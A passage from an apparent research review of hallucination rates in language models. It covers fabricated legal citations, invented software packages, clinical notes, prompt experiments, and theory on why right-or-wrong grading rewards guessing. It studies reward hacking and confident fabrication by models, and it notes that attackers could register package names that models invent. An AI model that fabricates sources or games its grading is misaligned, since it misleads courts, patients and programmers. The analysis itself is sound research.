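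An error detector also has to avoid flagging sound passages. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but about 59% of the passages it flagged were sound. If its flags had been used to set training rewards, they would have penalised sound passages more often than faulty ones. About 24% of the flags from Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, were wrong, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. Its F1 score of 68.8% was the best in the study. In practice, a higher proportion of both models' flags would probably be wrong, because about a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty, far more than in a typical brief.

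Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the register. The original briefs contained 27,949 different citations, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, mostly because lawyers had used the private numbering systems of Westlaw and Lexis. A program that treated every failed lookup as a fabrication would report a fabrication rate of about 10% for lawyers who wrote before ChatGPT existed, which is higher than the rate for GPT-5.1.

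The test set included 132 valid citations that CourtListener lacked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often searched elsewhere after a failed lookup. A failed lookup would be stronger evidence of hallucination in Canada, where the free national database CanLII has nearly every decision since 2001.

Models make far fewer mistakes when given the right text. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, along with 3,396 short claims about them. The models labeled each claim as supported, refuted or not found in the decision, and the best reached 97% accuracy.

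However, accuracy on real drafts could be well below 97%. Half of the claims contradicted the decision, and only a quarter were of the "not found" type, which was harder for the models. The models did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the decision never cites, a mistake that a model writing a brief is likely to make. The remaining errors also include accepting unsupported claims, and training would reward a model for making such claims.

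### Commercial legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools use retrieval to try to prevent hallucinations. The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% that UNC Law Library cites for these tools come from *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), who put about 200 legal questions to each tool and had people grade the answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support its claims. Citing *Rimstat* to support a point about bankruptcy would count under this rule.

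Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval seems to help, though less than the companies implied in their marketing.

The two tools with the lowest hallucination rate differed in accuracy. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only about a fifth accurately and gave an incomplete answer, or none, to more than 60%. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinations, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's.

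The companies have changed their products since these 2024 tests, but the problem persists. In April 2026, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* admitted to a federal appeals court that they had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains even when the tool comes from a trusted legal technology provider.

### Court decisions about invented citations

Charlotin's database is the best-known count of AI hallucinations that reach the courts. It had 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, the total had roughly tripled to 2,184. Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) separately counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by the end of that month.

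The United States accounts for 1,492 of the decisions in Charlotin's database. Of these, Vaquill counted 885 in which the person at fault had no lawyer and 587 that involved a lawyer. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 as of 12 October. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions worldwide also involve people representing themselves. These people often can't afford the databases they would need to spot an invented case.

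Charlotin's database can't give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI in more than passing, and a filing with six invented cases counts as one entry, the same as a filing with one. The database also can't be used to compare products, because 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified".

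The rise in court decisions about invented cases is more likely due to wider use of AI, longer lists of citations and more suspicious judges than to less reliable models. GPT-3.5 invented cases about four times as often as GPT-5.1 in the tests by Liu and colleagues, yet courts wrote few of these decisions while GPT-3.5 was the standard free model.

### Invented software packages

Programmers usually install some ready-made code, called packages, from public registers such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of code in these two languages. They extracted the name of every package the models recommended or tried to use, and counted a name as hallucinated if it was not in the register.

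Of 2.23 million package names that models generated, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The true rates were probably a little higher, because the test could not detect an invented name that matched a real package or one that somebody had already registered.

The models invented over 205,000 different package names. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker could do the most harm by registering the recurring names, because more programmers will see them.

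Recurring names may also be the hardest to remove by training. GRPO would penalise a name that appeared in one sampled answer among several sound ones, but not a name that appeared in all of them. The overall rate could then fall while the names most useful to attackers remained. Spracklen and colleagues did not test this, but their method of repeated runs could be used before and after training to measure one-off and recurring names separately.

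### Clinical notes and medical answers

In medicine, the hallucination rate depends heavily on whether the model has the relevant record. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check notes that a model had written from consultation transcripts. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors judged 44% of these hallucinations to be major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

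The doctors also looked for omissions and found that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained relevant information missing from the notes. Training to reduce hallucinations in notes needs to track both hallucinations and omissions, because a model can avoid unsupported statements by writing less, and omitting an allergy may harm a patient as much as inventing one.

Models hallucinate much more often when questions come without a patient record. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a set of tasks designed to provoke medical hallucinations. The typical general-purpose model avoided hallucinating in 76.6% of its responses, compared with 51.3% for the typical model built for medicine.

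### References and questions across fields

Early tests on academic references found high rates of fabrication. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated.

Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's also contained substantive mistakes, such as a wrong volume or date. A verifier that required every detail to match would therefore have rejected about 38% of GPT-4's references, twice the true fabrication rate. Both models are now very old, so these figures are more useful as a guide to counting fabrications than as evidence about current systems.

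Unusually, the AA-Omniscience benchmark applies one rule to several fields. In the first results, from November 2025, only three of the 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. It also came first in law and software engineering, while xAI's Grok 4 came first in health and in science and mathematics.

Scores soon improved. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of questions correctly and about 40% incorrectly, which would give it an index of around 14. But the improvement came from answering more questions correctly, because the model still rarely abstained when it lacked the correct answer. Different models also led in different fields, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to its performance in law or medicine alone.

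### Specialised and general models

The evidence so far suggests that models trained on legal or medical text invent more in their own field rather than less, although none of it comes from a clean comparison.

SaulLM-54B, a general model trained further on legal text, scored 3.77 in LegalCiteBench when it had to name the cases a court had cited. The slightly larger general model Llama-3.1-70B scored 3.82. SaulLM named specific cases in 97.7% of its low-scoring answers, so legal training had not taught it to abstain either. But it came first at finding citation errors, with 75.6 out of 100, while the next model scored 58.7. Legal text may have taught it what a normal citation looks like, which would help it both notice slightly wrong citations and write convincing fabrications.

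In software, Spracklen and colleagues measured the lowest hallucination rate in GPT-4 Turbo, a general model, while several open models built for programming did much worse. In medicine, Kim and colleagues found a gap of about 25 percentage points in favour of general models.

The specialised models in these studies were often smaller or older than the general ones, so the comparisons mix the effect of specialised training with the effects of size and age. A fair test would compare a specialised model with the general model it was built from. For SaulLM-54B that is Mixtral, which LegalCiteBench did not include. The results do show that training on a field's texts is not enough to stop a model from inventing things in that field.

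### Why these rates don't form a league table

The studies count different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Item counted | What makes it a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | answer about a random case | contradicts the record or the model's other answer | 58–88% |
| Liu and colleagues | citation in a draft | no such case, or the name and number don't match | 1–25% |
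| Magesh and colleagues | answer from a research tool | wrong, or the cited source doesn't support it | 17–33% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | package name | not in the register | 5% commercial, 22% open |
| Asgari and colleagues | sentence in a clinical note | the transcript doesn't support it | 1.5% |
| Walters and Wilder | academic reference | no such work | 18–55% |

The rates in the last column use different units, so they cannot be compared directly. Clinical notes look more than ten times as reliable as the best legal research tools, but their rate is per sentence, and a doctor uses the whole note. If errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination, and a GPT-5.1 legal draft with twelve citations has a 56% chance of containing at least one citation that is invented or mismatched. By this measure, both look less reliable than an answer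 from Lexis+ AI.

Even that comparison isn't fair, because the note-writing model had the transcript, GPT-5.1 chose its own cases, and Magesh and colleagues wrote some of their questions to be difficult. Converting every rate to the same unit would not make the tasks equally hard or the rules equally strict.

The rates are also weak evidence about the effect of rewards. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters don't publish how the models behind their products were trained, and the gap between 17% and 33% could equally come from the documents each tool retrieves or the instructions it gives the model. OpenAI changed more than reinforcement learning between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 and has not published enough detail to separate the effects, so the rise from 1.23% to 6.57% can't be attributed to reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of a reward, researchers need to start from one model, train copies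 of it with different rewards, and give every copy the same questions.

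## Experiments that change the task and keep the model fixed

The effect of the task is easier to isolate than the effect of a reward, because changing the task needs no training. Researchers can ask one model the same questions in different ways and measure how much the hallucination rate changes. Comparing separate studies can't isolate this effect, because the model and topic may differ as well as the prompt. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that studies in radiology, psychiatry and clinical rehabilitation found that 20% to 70% of references were fabricated, depending on the model version, how specific the prompt was and how much literature existed on the topic.

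### Four prompts for the same 900 questions

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) varied one factor at a time. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model. The study used 900 questions, split equally between US federal case law, academic research and medicine. Each field had 100 questions about well-known works, 100 about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 that were unanswerable because the work did not exist.

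Twelve checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, answered every question. They belong to three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1. Each family has a base checkpoint, which has only been pre-trained, and three post-trained ones, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at the final release.

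Each checkpoint answered each question under four prompts. The first was the question alone. The second also asked for at least two academic citations. The third said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and did not mention sources. The table shows the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, across all twelve checkpoints.

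| Prompt | Well-known works | Obscure works | Nonexistent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 16% | 29% | 55% |
| Asks for two citations | 45% | 51% | 61% |
| Asks for a long answer | 14% | 30% | 68% |
| Permits uncertainty | 11% | 8% | 14% |

The same twelve checkpoints fabricate in 8% to 68% of their answers, depending on the question and the prompt. An answer that cites nothing counts as free of fabrication, and Naboulsi excluded the few answers whose citations could not be checked at all.

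### Asking for sources

In Naboulsi's statistical model, adding a request for citations to the bare question raised the fabrication rate from 34% to 74% in post-trained checkpoints and lowered it from 9% to 0.8% in base checkpoints. The difference between these two changes, called the interaction, is 47.8 percentage points.

When asked for citations, the base checkpoints mostly cited nothing rather than citing more accurately. The OLMo 2 base checkpoint cited something in only 5% of its answers across all four prompts. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. That checkpoint fabricated more when asked for citations (72%, up from 48%), and Naboulsi could not explain why. With fifteen checkpoints, the interaction is 41.5 points, and the rise in fabrication among post-trained checkpoints is almost unchanged.

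A request for citations can also lead to a longer answer, which has more room for mistakes. The prompt asking for three paragraphs tests whether length explains the rise in fabrication. Post-trained checkpoints fabricated in 45% of those answers, 28.4 percentage points less than when asked for citations, so length explains only part of the rise.

That figure comes from a corrected version of the analysis. The pre-registered version accepted any citation that a database search had matched to a real work, but Naboulsi checked 20 of these by hand and found that 8 were fabricated. A language model with web search then rechecked 6,852 of the accepted citations and rejected 27%. Without this correction the gap is 12.6 points, still well above the 5-point threshold Naboulsi had set in advance for a real effect.

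Part of the effect arises because the request led to more citations per answer, and an answer is counted if it contains at least one fabrication. The request hardly changed how many answers contained a citation, but it raised the average number per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. Holding the number of citations constant shrinks the interaction on fifteen checkpoints from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no effect. Naboulsi points out that this doesn't cleanly separate the effect of having more citations from the request's other effects, because the request itself raised the number.

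The fabrication rate rose most for well-known works, from 16% to 45%. This is surprising if models fabricate only when they can't recall a source. It probably happened because a question about one famous paper needs only one citation, but the prompt required two. Among fields, the rise was steepest in law, from 18% to 54%, where the prompt required academic citations although the natural source is a court decision. A verifier that rewards a fixed number of references would create the same pressure to fabricate.

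### Reward hacking or following instructions

Naboulsi wanted to know whether models fabricate because post-training rewarded citations that nobody checked, which would be reward hacking.

Fabrication rises steeply across post-training. For obscure works, the estimated rate goes from 4.8% in base checkpoints to 56.7% in final ones. But base checkpoints rarely cite anything, so they have few chances to fabricate. Naboulsi's published counts allow a fairer comparison that uses only answers containing a citation.

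| Base → final checkpoint | Answers with a citation | Answers with a fabrication | Fabrications among answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21% → 80% | 9% → 53% | 44% → 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 19% → 84% | 9% → 41% | 49% → 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5% → 76% | 3% → 49% | 64% → 64% |

In two of the three model families, answers that cite a source are no more likely to contain a fabrication after post-training than before. But the models cite far more often, so users see many more invented sources. These results suggest that post-training mainly taught these models to cite.

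The timing also fits poorly with reward hacking. Most of the rise in fabrication had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which offers no reward to exploit. Preference training added to it. The final stage of Tülu 3, RLVR on mathematics and precise instructions, used a verifier that did not check citations. It barely changed the fabrication rate, which went from 51.1% to 52.8% in the smaller model and stayed at 40.7% in the larger.

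Naboulsi's main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if fabrication is a learned way of earning reward, it should rise most for obscure works, where a real source exists but the model can rarely recall it. It rose about as much for well-known works. The study ran only 12 of its 23 planned checkpoints, which gave it a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the estimate moved slightly in the opposite direction.

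In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a careless judge would prefer the post-trained answers, using a simple preference model that sees only the number of citations and how plausible their format, authors and journals look. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu 3 answers, half of them from post-trained checkpoints, and tested it on pairs of OLMo 2 answers. It preferred the post-trained answer 86% of the time. Among the 904 pairs in which both answers had the same number of citations, that rate fell to 52%, near chance, and 856 of those pairs were ties.

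The model favoured quantity, and convincing detail added almost nothing. A reward for citing sources would therefore favour the checkpoints that fabricate more. Naboulsi did not test the rewards used to train Tülu 3 or OLMo 2, so it is unknown whether they worked this way.

Naboulsi also tested whether probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect fabricated citations in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. A probe trained on general true and false statements could not distinguish real citations from fabricated ones, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained directly on citations scored 0.89 on new questions, and question difficulty did not explain its success. Some internal signal therefore correlates with fabrication, at least in this model. That signal could help to build a detector, but the correlation doesn't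 establish that the model represents a citation as fake.

Instruction-following explains the main results at least as well as reward hacking. Post-training teaches models to do what a prompt asks. A model that follows a request for two citations but can't look them up will invent some of them, even if training never rewarded invention. The long-answer prompt rules out length as the whole explanation, but it can't rule out instruction-following. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

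### A judge that changed during the study

These rates depend on the language model that judged the citations. In a sample of 150 citations, the model detected 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it labelled as fabricated were fabricated. Naboulsi alone labelled the sample used for this test, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed with those labels.

The judge's standards also shifted as it worked through 31,980 citations in sequence. It called 37% of the first 16,500 fabricated. Over the next 7,500 it searched less, and the figure rose to 49%. Its searching then recovered, but the figure for the remaining citations was still 50%. The mix of prompts, fields and models was nearly constant throughout, so the change was in the judge. When Naboulsi had it repeat 500 of its earlier judgments, about one in six verdicts changed.

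Naboulsi found no sign that the judge's drift affected some training stages more than others. It is less clear that the drift affected all prompts equally, because a test partway through suggested a difference (p = 0.04), though the same test on the full data did not (p = 0.12). The effect of asking for citations is too large for drift to explain, but the exact rates could easily be off by several points. If a judge like this were used in training, it would give the same citation different rewards in different weeks.

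### Permission to abstain

Adding one sentence that permitted uncertainty cut the fabrication rate from 55% to 14% for nonexistent works and from 29% to 8% for obscure works. No other change to the prompt lowered the rates nearly as much.

Naboulsi describes abstention in these models as near zero, but elsewhere gives an abstention rate of 41%. The 41% is the share of scored answers, across all four prompts, that cite nothing. The near-zero figure presumably covers something narrower, such as explicit refusals, but the paper doesn't define it. The sentence reduced the share of answers with a citation from 68% to 32%.

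Some of this improvement may come from models confidently describing nonexistent cases without citing them. The study counts such answers as free of fabrication, though they are still hallucinations. It also doesn't report how many correct citations the models stopped giving.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured both sides of this tradeoff. The test uses 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each with the description of a cited case's holding removed. A holding is what a court decided on a legal point. The model has to pick the missing holding from five options or choose "none of these". In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer.

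Six general language models still picked a holding in those passages, at rates from 38% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini. Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, picked a holding 30% of the time, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was available. The last two rows of the table follow from Demir's published rates.

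| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Picked a holding when none was right | 38% | 30% |
| Chose "none" when a right holding was listed | 4% | 26% |
| Wrong holdings as a share of all passages | 19% | 18% |
| Wrong holdings per 100 right ones | 32 | 43 |

Jev gave almost as many wrong holdings overall as Gemini, even though it looks safer in the first row. This is because Jev more often chose a wrong holding when the right one was available. It also found far fewer right holdings, so Gemini is the better model when judged by wrong holdings per 100 right ones.

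Combining models helped more than caution alone. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if another decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, agreed with it, wrong holdings fell from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person even though the right holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a holding was right. In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave an average confidence of 91% for the holdings it picked when none was right.

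Demir also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on passages with known answers, including "none" where that was correct. Before training, the model chose "none" far too often. Fine-tuning corrected this, and accuracy rose from 44% to 75%. But the model also picked a holding more often when none was right, in 38% of such passages, up from 22%.

### Questions with no right answer

The share of unanswerable questions in a test can change its result as much as the choice of model. Gemini picked a wrong holding in about 10% of Demir's passages when the right one was listed, and in 38% when it was not. Since 31% of the passages were unanswerable, the overall rate is 19%. It would be 24% if half were unanswerable and 10% if none were.

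Unanswerable questions also differ in difficulty. Naboulsi's checkpoints fabricated most often for works that did not exist. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 350 short questions, such as who wrote a named paper. By contrast, these models were more likely to abstain when the paper or artwork was invented than when it was real but obscure.

Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title does not appear in the training data, while an obscure one appears just often enough to make a guess worthwhile. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the newer models are more capable, the questions are shorter, and Naboulsi counted only fabricated citations.

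False premises that are close to the truth seem the hardest to spot. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, tested three freely available models on two data-protection laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. For each law, 18 of the 60 questions were traps that no article answers. Every prompt offered "no such article" as a reply.

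The models avoided the traps 89% of the time for the GDPR and 50% for the Saudi law. They did worst on deadlines that appear in the Saudi implementing regulations but not in the law itself, such as the 72 hours allowed for reporting a data breach. In six of nine replies, they attributed such a deadline to an article of the law. Another trap was a question about Article 32, which a later decree had repealed, and the models described its contents anyway in two of four replies. These samples are very small, but a busy lawyer might also miss such mistakes.

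### Access to search

Fan and colleagues' main benchmark measures hallucination when a model can look things up. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. Most of the legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues used to test commercial research tools. The prompt requires a citation for factual claims, and a judging model reads the cited source in full. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source can't be found as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. In programming, the hallucination rate is the share of answers that use a package or function that doesn't exist, or use one incorrectly.

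| Without search → with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 45% → 33% | 34% → 36% |
| Research | 84% → 30% | 75% → 53% |
| Medicine | 86% → 29% | 74% → 49% |
| Programming | 26% → 29% | 32% → 16% |

Search lowered the average rate from 60% to 30% for Opus and from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2. It more than halved some individual rates but slightly raised others.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference itself was wrong. Search cut the share of claims with this error from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2, and from 39% to 7% for Opus. Subtracting these claims from the totals leaves those that cite a real source that doesn't support them. Their share barely changed for GPT-5.2, from 47% to 46%, but halved for Opus, from 45% to 23%.

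With search, GPT-5.2 nearly stopped giving false references but still misdescribed real ones as often as before. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. Opus cited encyclopedias more often, and these are easier to read and perhaps to summarise correctly. Checking only whether the cited papers exist would have shown a large improvement in both models and missed most of the remaining hallucinations.

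These rates are high partly because the questions require detailed answers on specialised topics, the prompt requires citations, and a claim fails if any part of it lacks support. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of references but only 88% of content decisions. The two annotators agreed with each other on 93% of content decisions. Fan and colleagues did not run the same questions without requiring citations, so it is unknown how much that requirement raised the rates.

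Reasoning before answering also lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate, but more reasoning did not always lower it further. Without search, the model hallucinated on 46% of legal claims with reasoning switched off, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting tested.

### Later turns and other languages

In HalluHard's three-turn conversations, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine. One cause is that models reuse their own mistakes. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared in later turns, depending on the model.

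The questions also change, because another language model writes each follow-up based on what has already been said. Later questions may simply be more detailed and harder. In programming, hallucination rates fell over the conversation as broad requests narrowed to fixing one function, which also suggests that the type of question matters. Asking the third question in a fresh conversation would separate the effect of the history from that of the question.

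Alrajeh asked every question in both Arabic and English, and the language made little difference. On the traps, the models gave a wrong article in 30% of English replies and 31% of Arabic ones. Because of limits on free accounts, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned replies, 118 of them on traps, so the true gap could be up to about 17 points in either direction. Overall accuracy was higher in English for two of the models and in Arabic for the third.

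When asked which article covers a given subject, the models named the wrong article in 0% to 6% of replies about the GDPR and 60% to 77% of replies about the Saudi law. Switching to English did not help with the Saudi law, so the errors are probably due to how little the training data contains about it.

Alrajeh calls all of these wrong answers fabrications, but most name a real article on a different subject, so by the definition used here they are hallucinations and not fabrications. On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong articles were within three numbers of the right one. A list of valid article numbers would accept nearly all of these errors, so a verifier would have to compare the article's subject with the question. Confidence would not help find them either, because the models gave a confidence of at least 80% for 91% of the wrong citations.

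### What a reported rate has to state

The choice of questions changes hallucination rates most. Changing which law the questions covered raised the rate of wrong articles by more than 50 points in every model Alrajeh tested. The wording of the prompt has nearly as large an effect. Asking for citations raised the rate by about 40 points in Naboulsi's post-trained checkpoints. Permitting uncertainty lowered the rate for nonexistent works by 41 points. Search lowered the rate by as much as 56 points in one field and raised it by 3 in another. The language of the question had no measurable effect, though only one small study tested it.

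A hallucination rate therefore means little without the exact prompt, including whether it asks for sources or allows the model to abstain. Anyone reporting a rate should also state how many of the questions have no right answer, how obscure the others are, whether the model could search, which reasoning setting it used, and where in the conversation the questions appeared. For citations, they should give the average number per answer and explain how they treat answers with none.

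Comparing a model before and after training requires more than one prompt, because training can change how the model responds to the prompt's wording. Naboulsi's post-trained checkpoints fabricate 25 percentage points more often than the base ones when given the bare question, and 73 points more often when asked for citations. Testing only the bare question would miss about two-thirds of the larger gap.

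## Theory of what a reward makes it worthwhile to say

Guessing is worthwhile when a reward gives nothing for "I don't know", but penalising wrong answers can make it worthwhile to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this to explain hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pre-training makes a model produce some false statements even if its training text has none, and that right-or-wrong grading then gives developers a reason to leave them in. The paper is the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and most of its authors worked at OpenAI.

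### Why pre-training produces false statements

A model that writes only true statements must, in effect, be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning any language model into a classifier. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. The model labels an item valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that:

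error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model's output is false, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model gives to the texts it labels valid with those texts' share of the training distribution. If the two match, the model is calibrated in a narrow sense that concerns the probabilities of texts, not the confidence the model states.

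Suppose the training text never gives a certain judge's birthday. The model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is true and 364 are false. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. These labels are right for the false dates and wrong for the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The model labels no date valid, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model names a false date 99.7% of the time.

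Adding abstentions to the training text solves only part of the problem. If the answer in half of the texts about this birthday is "I don't know", a calibrated model will give that answer half the time and invent a date the other half. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but its abstention rate would be twice that of the training text. Its δ would then be 50%, and the bound would no longer rule out an error rate of zero.

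Pre-training tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the texts it labels valid, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training would normally make that correction. Post-training has no such tendency, which is why Kalai and colleagues wrote in the 2025 preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They note that a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

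### Facts that appear once

A real model has read about only some birthdays, and the number of facts it has seen exactly once gives an estimate of how many it has missed. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two local residents once each, in their obituaries. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are of people who appear only once. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing takes this 20% as the chance that the next mention would be of someone new, whose birthday a calibrated model would have to invent.

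Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear only once in its training data. The model may still remember the once-seen facts and get them right. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of this result, which did not allow for prompts or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

The theorem's exact lower bound is less than 20% because it subtracts several corrections. The largest is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

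Invented references fit this account badly, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Authors and publishers publicise their work, so a paper's details usually appear in many places and should rarely be once-seen facts. Yet references are a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their simplest example of a poor model is an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it uses only the words "out of". It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and is wrong at least half the time however much text it was trained on.

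The theory therefore explains errors about obscure details, such as the page number of a rarely cited decision, better than fabricated citations on well-studied topics. It also gives only a minimum error rate for pre-trained models, so a separate argument is needed to explain why the errors persist after post-training.

### Why right-or-wrong grading keeps the errors

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. A model asked for a judge's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess has an expected score of about 0.003, while an abstention scores 0. If a question has a finite list of plausible answers and one of them is right, at least one must have some chance of being right, so the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

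Most benchmarks grade this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten that appear on influential leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful abstention would probably earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing a hallucination would probably earn 5 or 6.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that gives far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Kalai and colleagues argue that such grading shapes models even when nobody trains on the benchmark, because developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and models.

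RLVR with a right-or-wrong reward applies the same pressure directly. In the earlier GRPO example, "I don't know" received the same negative advantage as a wrong year. Training on human preferences also has this problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference.

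### When a wrong answer carries a penalty

Now suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table gives this threshold for the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues use. The last two columns apply it to an invented set of 100 questions, split into five groups of 20. The model's chance of being right on each question is 95% in the first group, then 80%, 60%, 40% and 10% in the others.

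| Penalty L | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected right answers | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 57 | 43 |
| 1 | 50% | 47 | 13 |
| 3 | 75% | 35 | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 19 | 1 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 3 removes 38 wrong answers and 22 right ones. The penalty also limits the share of the model's answers that are wrong. If the model follows the rule and judges its chances correctly, that share stays below 1/(1 + L), which is 25% for a penalty of 3.

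C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input they are unsure about. In the version given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the system should reject when its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. This agrees with the L/(1 + L) version because, compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + L, so c is 1/(1 + L) and 1 − c is L/(1 + L). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the system doesn't need the exact probability. If c is 0.2, it only needs to determine whether the probability is above 80%, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

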